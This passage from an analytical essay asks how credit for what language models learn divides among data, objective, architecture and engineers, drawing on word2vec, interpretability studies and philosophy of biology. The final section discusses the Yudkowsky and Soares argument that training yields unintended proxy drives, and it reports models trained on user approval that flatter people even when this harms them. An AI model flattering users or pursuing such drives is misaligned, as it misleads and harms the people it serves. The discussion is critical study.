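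Anyone with the text could calculate this number by counting words. The data determines the PMI, the objective determines that PMI is the right target, and the engineer chooses k. Training contributes a way of getting there. (The individual numbers in a word's list are another matter. If we rotate all the lists together, every w·c stays the same, so the random starting values influence which numbers a word ends up with. The objective and the data fix only the relations between words.)

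In practice the lists are never long enough to reproduce the complete table of word pairs exactly. Levy and Goldberg used 1.5 billion tokens from Wikipedia, with 189,533 different words, so the table has about 36 billion entries. Even with 1,000 numbers in each list, word2vec has only about 379 million numbers, so it has to compress the table. This is why Levy and Goldberg call the process factorisation.

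They compared word2vec with two methods that skip the training. One uses the table itself, with negative entries set to zero, and the other compresses that table by algebra, much as latent semantic analysis does. This is how the best version of each performed:

| Test | Table of counts | Table compressed by algebra | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity, WordSim353 (correlation with human ratings) | 0.687 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
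| Word similarity, MEN (correlation with human ratings) | 0.721 | 0.735 | 0.716 |
| Mixed analogies (% correct) | 65.5 | 56.7 | 61.9 |
| Grammatical analogies (% correct) | 46.6 | 44.8 | 62.7 |

Counting was at least as good as training for judging which words are similar. This is a problem for Wright, because compiling a table of counts involves no evolution. But Word2vec did much better than counting on grammatical analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest". Levy and Goldberg suspect this is because training gives more weight to frequent pairs, and common words like "the" and "had" carry much of the grammatical information.

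The table of counts came within 0.0001 per cent of the best possible value of the objective, whereas word2vec with 1,000 numbers per list missed it by 6 to 7 per cent. Yet word2vec was better at grammatical analogies. When a network can't reach the optimum, its performance depends on which approximation it ends up with, and that depends on the length of the lists and the method of fitting them as well as on the objective and the data.

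### Predicting the order of learning

In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) worked out the compromise for a slightly simplified word2vec. They split a table of word associations, closely related to PMI, into independent patterns, each with a strength λ. One pattern might separate words about music from words about government. If each list holds d numbers, the model ends up with the d strongest patterns.

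They also predicted when the model learns each one. If a pattern starts at a small size s², the time it takes is roughly

(1/λ) × ln(λ/s²).

With a starting size of 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 takes about 2.1 units of time to learn, one of strength 1 takes 6.9, and one of strength 0.5 takes 12.4. The model therefore learns in steps, strongest pattern first. Karkada and colleagues trained their simplified model on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and its learning closely resembled that of the real word2vec. Each of the strongest patterns corresponded to a recognisable topic.

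Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, had found the same order in a simpler setting. Their network learned to separate animals from plants before it separated birds from fish, because the broader distinction explained more of the data. The clear stages were due to depth, since a network without a middle layer learned all the patterns at about the same time. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this analysis to a simplified next-token predictor and shows that weighting the errors differently can also make the patterns develop together. The order of learning therefore depends on the architecture and objective that engineers choose, even when the data stays the same.

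The most celebrated ability of word2vec is arithmetic with meanings. If you take the list for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest list is often that of "queen". As Karkada and colleagues point out, the objective does not ask for this. But it does ask for logarithms. Imagine that royal words occur near "throne" 20 times as often as other words do, and that female words occur near "she" 8 times as often. Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions:

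| Word | Association with "throne" | Association with "she" |
|---|---|---|
| man | 0 | 0 |
| woman | 0 | 2.08 |
| king | 3.00 | 0 |
| queen | 3.00 | 2.08 |

King minus man plus woman is (3.00, 2.08), the vector for queen. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski et al., 2025) analyses a model of this kind and finds that the analogies are much more robust with logarithms than with plain ratios.

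Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues proposed an explanation along these lines in 2014, a year after word2vec, but researchers were still working out the details a decade later. In 2019 *What the Vec?* still described what the program's parameters learn, and why that is useful, as largely "a mystery". Idem is right that researchers set out to represent meaning, but his claim that they had a pretty clear idea of what they were doing is truer of their goal than of their grasp of the mathematics. The researchers were surprised, as Wright says, but it doesn't follow that the machine found something on its own, since the analogies were already implicit in the word counts and the objective.

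### From word2vec to language models

A language model's loss also has a minimum, which it reaches when the model's probabilities match those of the text. Dalla Riva proved what this requires of the model's internal representations. Suppose that in one situation the next word is "harbour" 80 per cent of the time and "storm" 20 per cent, and that in another, equally common situation the percentages are reversed. A model that distinguishes the two situations can reach an average loss of 0.50. A model that treats them as the same does best by predicting 50 per cent for each word, which gives a loss of 0.69. If the next word had the same probabilities in both situations, merging them would not raise the loss.

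In general, the best predictor must preserve every distinction that affects the next word somewhere in the training text, and the simplest such predictor preserves no others. Dalla Riva checked this on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto* in several languages. As he included more contexts, the number of groups of languages that an ideal predictor must tell apart rose from one to five. He stresses that the theorem describes the target of training and doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach it.

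The target can explain some surprisingly specific structures. In a number of language models, the lists for the twelve months lie in a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this to word counts. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the gap between them, so January and February occur together roughly as often as June and July. For evenly spaced points on a circle, w·c also depends only on the gap. On a circle of radius 1, it is 0.87 for neighbouring months, 0 for months three apart and −1 for opposite months.

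The same reasoning predicts a curved line for historical years, because years don't repeat, and a distorted map for American states. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. They couldn't explain why models arrange concepts in hierarchies, such as animals, birds and owls. A few months later, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traced these hierarchies to word counts as well. On average, words further apart in a family tree of concepts occur together less often.

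But word counts don't capture how language models use context. "May" can be a month or a verb. When the prompt makes clear that it is a month, the circle becomes more regular from one layer to the next, and the theory doesn't explain how. Word2vec gives "May" the same list of numbers in every sentence, while a transformer calculates a new one from the context, and much of its usefulness comes from that calculation.

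### Structures that nobody specified

The objective determines which predictions are best, but different calculations can lead to the same predictions. For example, a pupil can answer multiplication questions from memory or by working them out, and the answers alone may not show which. To find out what training adds, we have to look at how the network calculates its predictions.

Addition on a clock face is the best-understood example. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the numbers start again after 12. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned this kind of sum with 113 numbers instead of 12. It was trained on 30 per cent of the possible sums. At first it memorised those and failed on the rest, but much later in training it got nearly all of the rest right.

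The network had turned the numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock, nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five hours is 150 degrees. The network can add the angles with two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b
sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

With a = 270° and b = 150°, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the position of two o'clock. With 113 numbers, neighbouring positions are only about 3 degrees apart and hard to distinguish, so the network used several circles at once, going round each at a different speed.

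Nanda's team noticed regular waves in the parameters, then tested their explanation by removing frequencies from the network. Removing the few that the method needs ruined the network's answers, while removing the others did no harm. This is unusually strong evidence about what a network does, but it comes from a tiny network with one task. In the same year, Andrey Gromov showed that people can write down suitable weights for a simple type of network with a formula, though nobody had done so before a network learned the sums.

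It is less clear how typical the method is. Also in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks on the same sums and found that some of them averaged the two positions on the circle instead of multiplying as the formulas require. Small changes to the architecture or the random starting values could change the method. The data and objective fixed the right answers, but not how to calculate them. Large models may not use the same method either. In 2026 Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reported that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as months.

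*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes ahead when it writes couplets. Given a first line that ended with "grab it", the model had "rabbit" and "habit" active as candidate endings before it wrote the first word of the second line. This surprised Anthropic's researchers, who had expected the model to write the second line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end.

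To see this, the team built a substitute for the model out of parts that are easier to interpret, and traced which parts influenced which. They then suppressed "rabbit" in the real model, and it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". So the planned word affected the words leading up to it.

The substitute only approximates the real model, and the team said their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The behaviour also varies between models. Jatin Nainani and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, improvised the same kind of rhyme instead of planning it. Next-token prediction evidently doesn't guarantee planning, but it does reward it, because poets choose their words to lead up to a rhyme, and a good guess at the rhyme makes those words easier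 to predict.

### A workspace inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues made the most ambitious claim of this kind in July 2026, arguing in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have developed a counterpart to conscious access in people. They draw on global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised unconscious processes, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a shared space that all of them can use.

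Their method measures which words a model is ready to output. They take the numbers in a middle layer, calculate how a small change in them would affect the probability of each word now or later in the text, and average the results over a thousand prompts to remove effects specific to one context. This gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary, and only a few are strongly active at a time. The researchers call the space of combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

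When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply, the J-space included "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. When they suppressed the J-space, a model could still write fluently and analyse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In other tests, the J-space also behaved as a workspace should. For instance, instructions could bring a concept into it while the model was writing about something else.

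The researchers found the J-space by looking for what a model can put into words, so its contents are, as expected, reportable. The discovery is that the model also reasons with them. Gurnee and colleagues say this was unexpected because the brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate between regions, while a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction.

In one respect, however, the architecture makes something like this easier. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to the same running list of numbers, which the paper describes as a shared memory. Engineers put it there to make deep networks trainable, but they didn't decide that a small part of it should carry the concepts a model reasons with.

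Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains responses from invited experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain's workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and that the report changed partly as a result. Their scrutiny is useful because they know the theory well, but it is not an independent replication of the experiments.

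Gurnee and colleagues list several differences from the brain. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and they don't know whether concepts compete for entry to the workspace as sharply as they seem to in people. Their method also misses concepts that take more than one token to write. They take no position on whether models have experiences. *J-Space* (2026), a sceptical article on Hugging Face, notes that researchers have announced ways to read a model's mind many times before. Even so, if the main result holds up, it supports Wright's case much better than word meanings do, because nobody designed a language model to have a workspace, whereas researchers had aimed at representing meaning since the 1950s.

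### What the writers of the text contributed

Wright and Idem argue about how much credit training and engineers deserve. Neither gives much to the people who wrote the text, although their own arguments suggest those people deserve some. Wright told Mounk that training reverse-engineers some of the brain's built-in structure from human language. If so, that structure had already left traces in the language. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro call the training text a static archive of human thought. They give an estimate, which they got from ChatGPT, that a person would need 2,855 years of continuous reading to get through GPT-3's training text.

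Colour is a good example of what writers supply. According to Karkada and colleagues, language models that have processed only text represent hues in a circle, like a colour wheel. Sighted people wrote about orange sunsets and about colours that clash or blend, and their word choices preserved some of that arrangement.

Experiments that change only the data give some idea of how much depends on it. Karkada's team deleted every entry for a pair of months from their Wikipedia table, 144 entries out of 625 million, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May because of its other meaning.) Words such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often near some months than others, and together they were enough to put the months in order. A circle still appeared when the team kept only the months and a handful of strongly seasonal words, but not when they replaced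 the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen". The order came from thousands of sentences about things like skiing in December, written by people who weren't trying to teach a machine the calendar.

In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and their labels. The models learned to pick up new labels from examples in the input only when the data resembled language in two ways: many characters were rare, and a character that occurred once in a sequence was likely to occur again soon, as an unusual name does in a news article. With more evenly spread data, the models memorised the labels in their parameters instead. Recurrent networks of a similar size didn't acquire the ability even from the language-like data. So the way people write may be partly responsible for in-context learning, the ability that Buckman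 compares to human learning, but in this experiment the architecture was necessary too.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans give a larger role to the people who wrote the training text. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), they compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know. A market price sums up the knowledge of many buyers and sellers who never meet, and a language model similarly sums up and reorganises what many people have written. They argue that it is a mistake to think of a large model as an intelligent agent in its own right. On this view, the model's grasp of meaning is surprising mostly because it shows how much meaning the text contains.

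That fits the colour wheel and the calendar very well, but it fits the clock arithmetic badly. The network there trained on computer-generated sums, with no human text, and still developed a method that no one had shown it. Reinforcement learning on problems with automatic checks falls in between, since the model starts from human text and then trains on its own attempts. Summarising is also not simple. The sentences about skiing existed long before anyone could turn them into a program that answers questions about December.

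### Do different networks find the same representations?

If the objective and the data largely fix what a network learns, networks with different architectures should end up with similar representations. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed that large models trained on many tasks are converging on a shared statistical picture of the world. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

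Their main test used pictures with captions. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether the same items were close together in both. For example, if a vision model placed a photograph of a harbour near photographs of ships, a matching language model would place their captions near each other too. Better language models agreed more closely with the vision models. Some of the vision models had never trained on text, so the agreement couldn't simply come from reading the same web pages. But the best agreement was about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh and colleagues said they didn't know whether that was strong agreement, with noise accounting for the gap, or weak agreement.

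Gröger and colleagues challenged this in 2026. According to Dalla Riva, they showed that much of the apparent agreement between models in overall arrangement is an artefact of scale, but that agreement about close neighbours remains. For example, two models may both place harbours near ships without organising everything else in the same way.

Convergence is also ambiguous evidence about credit. Most leading language models are transformers trained on overlapping collections of web text with nearly the same objective, so any of these shared features could explain a resemblance between them. Comparisons between very different systems are more informative. The months form a circle both in large transformers and in word2vec, which has no attention and hardly any architecture, and the common cause is almost certainly the text. By contrast, the networks that learned clock arithmetic reached different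 methods from the same data after small changes in design. The data seems to have more control over how a network arranges words than over what the network does with them, as with word2vec, which arranges the months correctly but can't write a sentence.

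## Can credit be divided among causes that need each other?

When Idem says that Wright gives training too much credit, he treats credit as a quantity. But neither an architecture nor data does anything without the other, so it isn't obvious how much credit each would get. Biologists had the same problem with genes and environment long before language models existed.

### Bricks and mortar

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, first published in 1974) separates two questions that people often confuse. One is which of two possible causes produced something, as when a doctor asks whether a fever comes from influenza or malaria. The other is how much each cause contributed when several acted together. Lewontin thought the argument over nature and nurture came from confusing these questions, as if a trait had to come either from genes or from the environment.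 Asking whether evolution or engineers made a language model risks the same mistake.

Lewontin argued that the second question often has no numerical answer. If two men build a wall and both lay bricks, we can count the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thought it absurd to calculate their shares from the amounts of mortar and brick in the wall.

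In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished how much a cause contributed from how much difference it made. If one tap puts 20 litres into a tank and another puts in 40, the two questions have the same answer, because each tap adds the same amount whether or not the other is running. When causes need each other to have any effect, we can still ask what difference each one makes, but the answer depends on what else is present.

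Suppose that a developer tries an old and a new architecture, each with little and with much training data, and gets these invented scores:

| | Little data | Much data |
|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 20 | 40 |
| New architecture | 25 | 80 |

If the effects simply added up, the new architecture with much data would score 45. It scores 80, so 35 points appear only when the developer makes both changes. The credit each change seems to deserve then depends on which came first:

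| Order of the changes | Points from architecture | Points from data |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture first | 5 | 55 |
| Data first | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 22.5 | 37.5 |

Measuring how much the finished model's score would drop without each cause doesn't show how to divide the credit. The score would fall by 40 points with the old architecture and by 55 with little data. Those losses add up to 95 points, which is more than the model's whole score.

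### Explaining differences instead

Biologists often avoid this problem by asking about variation. They can't say how many centimetres of one man's height come from his genes, but they can estimate how much of the variation in height across a population is associated with variation in genes. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) accepts that crediting either factor in a single case makes no sense, though one factor may be responsible for more of the variation in a population.

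Lewontin objects that the usual statistical method, the analysis of variance, describes only the population studied. In the invented example, architecture accounts for every difference between the developers' scores if they all have a lot of data, and data accounts for every difference if they all have the new architecture, even though the way architecture and data affect a model hasn't changed.

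He also pointed out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. With one model of each of the four kinds, the standard deviation of their scores is about 23.6. If every developer then adopts the new architecture, half the models score 25 and half score 80, and the standard deviation rises to 27.5 because differences in data matter more with that architecture.

Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, which lists the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. In his fruit fly example, Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky had measured how well larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. Many of the survival curves crossed, so a chromosome that did well at one temperature could do badly at another. The table of four scores is a small norm of reaction, and so are the curves Gundlach's team fitted to the loss of transformers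 and LSTMs at different computing budgets. Developers can use such curves to predict how changing the architecture will affect loss at a given budget, which they can't do with a single percentage.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's own examples blur the difference between effects and measurable factors. Finding that one plant variety does better than another is only a first step towards identifying which of its properties is responsible. Similarly, "new architecture" may stand for a dozen changes, and a table of scores doesn't show which of them helped.

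### What the average of 22.5 means

Economists call the averages in the example Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed the method in 1953 for dividing what a group gains by cooperating. Each participant gets the average of what it adds over every order in which the group could form. Shapley proved that only this method meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole gain.
- Participants who always add the same amount get equal shares.
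- A participant who never adds anything gets nothing.
- If the group has two separate projects, a participant's shares in them add up to its share in the combined project.

With two causes, the method gives each one the points it adds alone and half of the points that need both. The architecture gets 5 + 17.5 = 22.5 points, and the data gets 20 + 17.5 = 37.5. Splitting the 35 shared points equally is a rule about fairness, and nobody could confirm the split by examining the model. By the same rule, a man who mixes the mortar and a man who lays the bricks each get half the credit for a wall, even if one worked for an hour and the other for a week.

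The result also depends on how we count the participants, even if the model stays the same. Suppose one team collects the extra text and another cleans it, and neither job helps without the other. There are now three participants and six possible orders. The architecture adds 5 points in four of them and 40 in the other two, so its average falls from 22.5 to 16.7. Each data team gets 21.7.

The architecture's share also depends on whether we measure the gain in points or as a ratio. In points, the architecture gets 22.5 of the 60 gained, or 37.5 per cent. As a ratio, the score quadrupled, and the architecture multiplied it by 1.25 or by 2, depending on the order. Averaging the logarithms of those two factors gives the architecture 33 per cent. Gundlach's team also used logarithms to calculate shares for the transformer and other inventions, so those shares measure something different from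 shares of a test score.

The method leaves the first 20 points undivided, although the old architecture and the small dataset needed each other just as much. So 22.5 is a reasonable answer for two teams who want a fair way to split a bonus for the improvement, but it doesn't measure how much of the model is due to the architecture.

Some philosophers still want responsibility to follow causal contribution. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) proposes that people can be partly responsible for an outcome because they partly caused it. Such an account needs a measure of partial causation, and any measure for interacting causes involves choices like the ones above.

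### Darwin's builder

Variation and natural selection also need each other, but Charles Darwin still ranked them. He imagined an architect building with uncut stones that had fallen from a cliff, using wedge-shaped fragments for the arches and long ones for the lintels. Physical laws determined the shape of every stone, but those laws had nothing to do with the building. Darwin concluded that variation is indispensable but "sinks to a quite subordinate position in importance in comparison with selection".

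In *Darwin's architect metaphor*, Cooperrider traces the image to a letter Darwin dictated in November 1863. Darwin developed it in *The Variation of Animals and Plants Under Domestication* (1868), adding that we should admire the architect more for using rough stones than for using stones shaped for the purpose.

Darwin ranked the architect above the stones by asking which of them explains why the parts of the building fit together. The stones fell without regard to the building, so the fit has to come from the architect's choices. The ranking doesn't depend on how much of the building would be missing without each, since removing either would leave no building.

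The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould held that selection can be creative only if variation is plentiful, small in its effects and undirected. If variation already tended towards useful forms, whatever gave it that tendency would do the creative work, and selection would only remove the failures.

The Harvard botanist Asa Gray, one of Darwin's main supporters in America, thought that God had guided variation. St. Clair's *Darwinism and Design* quotes Darwin's reply that, however much he might have wished to, he could not agree that variation "has been led along certain beneficial lines", as a farmer leads water to his fields.

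Gray's idea fits gradient descent much better than it fits hares, because the gradient directs each change to the parameters. Gould's condition therefore fails. By Darwin's reasoning, the fit between a trained model and its task should then count in favour of the source of that direction, which is the slope of a loss function that people chose.

This helps Idem, but less than it may seem to. Gray's God would have known where the channels led, but the engineers supplied a rule for descending the slope without knowing what network it would produce. The slope also depends on the text as well as the formula for cross-entropy. That formula is the same whether the text is in English or Dutch, so it can't explain by itself why a model associates ships with harbours.

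### What did selection explain in the first place?

Sober had argued for a narrower limit on what selection can explain in 1984. He claimed that natural selection explains why a trait is common in a population, but not why any particular animal has it. *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* illustrates his claim with a woman who chooses only blue-eyed partners. Her preference helps explain why all her partners have blue eyes, but not why one of them, Thom, has blue eyes rather than brown, because his eyes were blue before she met him.

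Neander, from whom Arthur took the term "cumulative selection", replied that this overlooks how selection builds on its own results. Suppose a useful trait in hares requires two mutations, A and B, and A is already useful alone. In a population with 100,000 births per generation, one hare in 1,000 carries A, and B occurs once in every 100,000 births. B will then arise in a hare that carries A about once in 1,000 generations. Once selection has spread A to every hare, this will happen about once per generation. Selection therefore makes the combination a thousand times more likely to arise, which a process that only removed the unfit could not do.

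Sober accepted that selection can change which combinations are likely to appear, but he held that a particular hare has its traits because of what it inherited and how it developed. Part of the dispute is whether that hare could have had different parents. If it could not, then without selection it would not have existed at all, rather than existing with different traits. In *The negative view of natural selection*, Birch (2012) finds it surprising that the reach of a biological explanation should depend on such a question. He argues that Sober's side uses a faulty test of whether one fact helps to explain another.

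Cheng, in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, thinks the two sides are partly answering different questions. One wants to explain the whole fact that an animal has a trait, and the other only why it has that trait instead of some alternative. But he thinks Sober's claim fails as a general rule. Bacteria, for example, can pick up genes from their neighbours. If selection made a gene common among the neighbours, then selection helps explain why a particular bacterium acquired it.

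Sober's limit doesn't apply to gradient descent, because the same model lasts from one step to the next and every step changes it. The training steps are part of why this model gives "harbour" a high probability, just as a person's schooling is part of why she can read. To explain what a single model can do, Wright would do better to compare training with learning than with selection.

The limit matters more for the competition among architectures. Developers' preference for SwiGLU explains why so many models contain it, but not why it multiplies two sets of numbers together. It does that because Noam Shazeer wrote it that way.

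### Switches and dials

Philosophers use the term causal selection for picking out some of the many necessary factors as "the causes" and leaving the rest in the background. Biologists, for example, tend to explain traits by genes, though a gene can do nothing without the rest of the cell. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, traces the puzzle to John Stuart Mill, who asked what could justify causal selection apart from our own interests. *Causal selection in context* (2025) reports that philosophers usually look for an answer in features that scientists' preferred causes share.

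One such feature is causal specificity. A radio has an on-off switch and a tuning dial, and the music depends on both. But the switch only determines whether there is any sound, while each position of the dial brings in a different station, so the dial is the more specific cause. If all settings are equally likely, knowing the position of the switch can give 1 bit of information about the result, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. Knowing the position of a dial with 16 stations can give 4 bits.

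Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, discusses specificity along with stability and proportionality. A causal relationship is stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change, and proportional if we describe the cause with neither too much detail nor too little. In the invented example, the effect of the new architecture is not very stable, since it ranges from 5 to 40 points depending on the data.

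*Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott 2017) applies the idea to the growth of body parts. A single protein can trigger the formation of an entire organ. When researchers switched on a gene called *eyeless* in the legs of fruit flies, eyes grew there. An eye is very complicated, but the gene that triggers its growth does not contain the plan for it. Biologists call such a cause permissive, and they call a cause that determines the details instructive.

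The parts of a training run differ in the same way, although where each one belongs depends on which result we want to explain.

| Cause | What changes when people alter it | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The language, facts and associations that the model acquires | High for content |
| Objective | Which features of the data matter, and which answers score well | Low to high, depending on how much people write into it |
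| Architecture | How much computation learning takes, and how the network calculates its answers | Low for content, higher for methods |
| Optimiser | Mainly the speed of learning, and to some extent which solution the network reaches | Low for content |
| Random starting values | The individual numbers in the finished network | High for the numbers, usually low for abilities |

Training data can control a network's answers in detail. In the experiment with random labels, each label determined the network's answer for one photograph. No choice of architecture gives an engineer such detailed control over what a network learns. Replacing a transformer with an LSTM mostly changed how efficiently the network learned, although in the clock arithmetic experiments small changes to the architecture also changed the method the network learned.

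The objective is the hardest to classify, because it can range from a general formula, such as cross-entropy, to a complete answer, such as the sine wave Whitelam's team chose. Rewards for mathematics or programming fall between the two. Idem therefore has a stronger case when he credits designers with a skill they wrote tests for than when he credits them with everything next-token prediction produced.

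Waters adds that a cause matters for explanation when its actual variation in a population makes a difference to a trait, as *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* summarises his view. DNA sequences differ from one animal to the next, whereas much of the machinery that reads them is the same. Most leading language models are transformers that began by predicting the next token, so architecture explains relatively little of the difference between two of them. It explains much more of the difference between a model from 2023 and one from 2012. So even if we judge causes by their specificity, how much a cause explains still depends on which population we consider, as Lewontin argued.

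Credit also depends on more than how specifically a cause shapes the result. The random number generator is a very specific cause of the parameters, and it deserves no praise. The inventor of the printing press had almost no influence on the words in any particular book, but he deserves credit for making so many books possible. The people who built the transformer have a similar claim to credit.

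*Heritability and Genetic Causation* (Oftedal 2005) draws a distinction that expresses that claim better. A triggering cause sets off an effect, and a structuring cause explains why the trigger has that effect. When a visitor rings a doorbell, pressing the button is the triggering cause, and the electrician's wiring of the bell to the button is the structuring cause. In training, each batch of text triggers a change in the model's parameters, and the change is usually an improvement because engineers set up the calculation that turns text into gradients. Oftedal uses the distinction to explain why Lewontin and the philosopher Neven Sesardic disagreed about genes, suggesting that they had different concepts of genetic causation in mind. Wright and Idem may disagree for a similar reason, since Idem can point to the structure that people built and Wright to detailed contents that nobody built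 into it.

### Does a mechanical explanation leave room for a designer?

When Idem put himself on the "intelligent design" side, he meant that people built language models. In its usual sense, intelligent design is the view that an intelligent cause explains certain features of living things better than natural selection does. A writer for Science and Culture, a site that publishes arguments for this view, has tried to support it with an example from AI. The target is Richard Dawkins, who, according to the article, came to believe that the chatbot Claude was conscious after talking to it. The argument goes roughly like this:

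1. Dawkins thinks that Claude's answers come from a mind, although mechanical steps fully account for them.
2. So he must accept that a full mechanical account of something doesn't exclude intelligence as its cause.
3. He rejects a designer of living things because natural selection accounts for them mechanically.
4. Therefore, he is inconsistent, and natural selection doesn't exclude a designer.

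Training a language model supports the general point in the second step, whether or not Claude thinks. Ordinary arithmetic explains every change from the random starting values to the finished parameters, and people designed the procedure. So something can have both a complete mechanical explanation and a designer.

The comparison with animals is weaker because intelligence has a different role in each case. If Claude thinks, the mechanism that produces its answers does the thinking. The designer in the writer's conclusion is a separate being responsible for the mechanism or its products. The equivalent of Dawkins's belief would be that natural selection itself thinks, which neither side believes.

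A designed process can produce features that nobody designed. No one designed the induction circuits that researchers later found in language models, even though people designed the training. In an old example on the Darwin Correspondence Project's website, people playing a game with balls aim by design, but some properties of the balls "would have existed" even if the players had never been born. Similarly, engineers made use of patterns in English that they hadn't put there.

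Darwin raised the same difficulty about his fallen stones, in a passage that the blog Evolving Thoughts reproduces. He granted that an all-knowing Creator must have foreseen every result of the laws of nature, but asked whether we could reasonably say that the Creator intended certain rocks to take certain shapes so that a builder could use them. If not, the Creator could have designed the laws without designing the hummingbird. The gap between designing a process and designing its results is wider for language models, because the engineers didn't even foresee many of the results.

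A Darwinian can accept all of this and still ask for evidence that a designer of living things exists. We know about the engineers of Olmo 3 because they published their names, code and data, not because we inferred their existence from the quality of its answers. Their records also show which decisions they made and what they hoped to achieve. Sober argues against intelligent design that unless we know something independently about a designer's aims and abilities, we can't say what the designer would probably have made, so we can't test the hypothesis.

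The writer for Science and Culture also appeals to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a machine by reading their messages. The writer asks why the sequence of DNA can't reveal an intelligent cause if text on a screen can. But the judge has more than the text to go on, because she has talked to people all her life and knows that one of the two candidates is a person. An archaeologist who identifies a stone tool likewise knows that people lived in the area and how they worked stone.

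Researchers can also investigate whether something directs variation. In a training run, they can read the code and see the gradient being calculated. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück looked for such direction in bacteria by growing many separate cultures and then exposing each to a virus. If the virus had caused protective mutations, every culture should have contained a similar number of resistant bacteria. Instead, most had few or none and a handful had very many, as would happen if the mutations had arisen at random times before the virus was introduced.

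## What follows for risk and responsibility?

People who compare training with evolution usually want to draw a conclusion about danger. Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison to argue that advanced AI will have goals nobody intended, while other writers use dog breeding or domestication to argue that AI may be easier to control. Another question is whether a company is less responsible for behaviour that none of its engineers wrote. In each case we can ask whether the conclusion depends on the comparison.

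### Squirrels and sugar

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares begin with squirrels. A squirrel hides nuts because it has an urge to, and probably doesn't know that they will feed it in winter. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before they could have had brains able to plan for them, and natural selection could produce an urge much more easily than an ability to plan. The urge is fairly crude. Squirrels fail to recover more than 70 per cent of the nuts they hide, according to a handful of studies they mention.

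The human taste for sugar has a similar history. Sweet foods used to be a good source of energy, so people who liked them tended to leave more children. Now that shops are full of sweets, the same taste damages our health. Yudkowsky and Soares call such a drive a proxy, because it stands in for something else that selection favoured. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but it produced creatures that want other things, such as sugar and friendship, which used to go along with having descendants.
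2. It did so because it acted on outward results and kept the mechanisms that were easiest to reach.
3. Gradient descent also acts on outward results, and it also tends to find the easiest mechanism that improves the score.
4. Therefore, a trained AI will probably have drives that went along with high scores in training but differ from what its developers wanted.
5. An AI far more intelligent than people would find new ways to satisfy those drives, as people did when they invented sweets, and the results could be disastrous for us.

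Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers therefore play the role of natural selection rather than of an engineer. This overstates the resemblance, because developers choose the data and rewards, test the result and can retrain it. But the argument doesn't depend on developers being as passive as natural selection, only on the third premise, which is about gradient descent.

They also have an example from AI. People often approve of answers that flatter them, so training on users' approval has made some models flatter people even when it harms them. Helping users and winning their approval both earned high scores, so the training data did not separate the two. This supports the fourth step without relying on a comparison with animals. It falls far short of establishing the fifth, though, because a habit of flattery is not a long-term goal, and developers can change the training once they notice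 the flattery.

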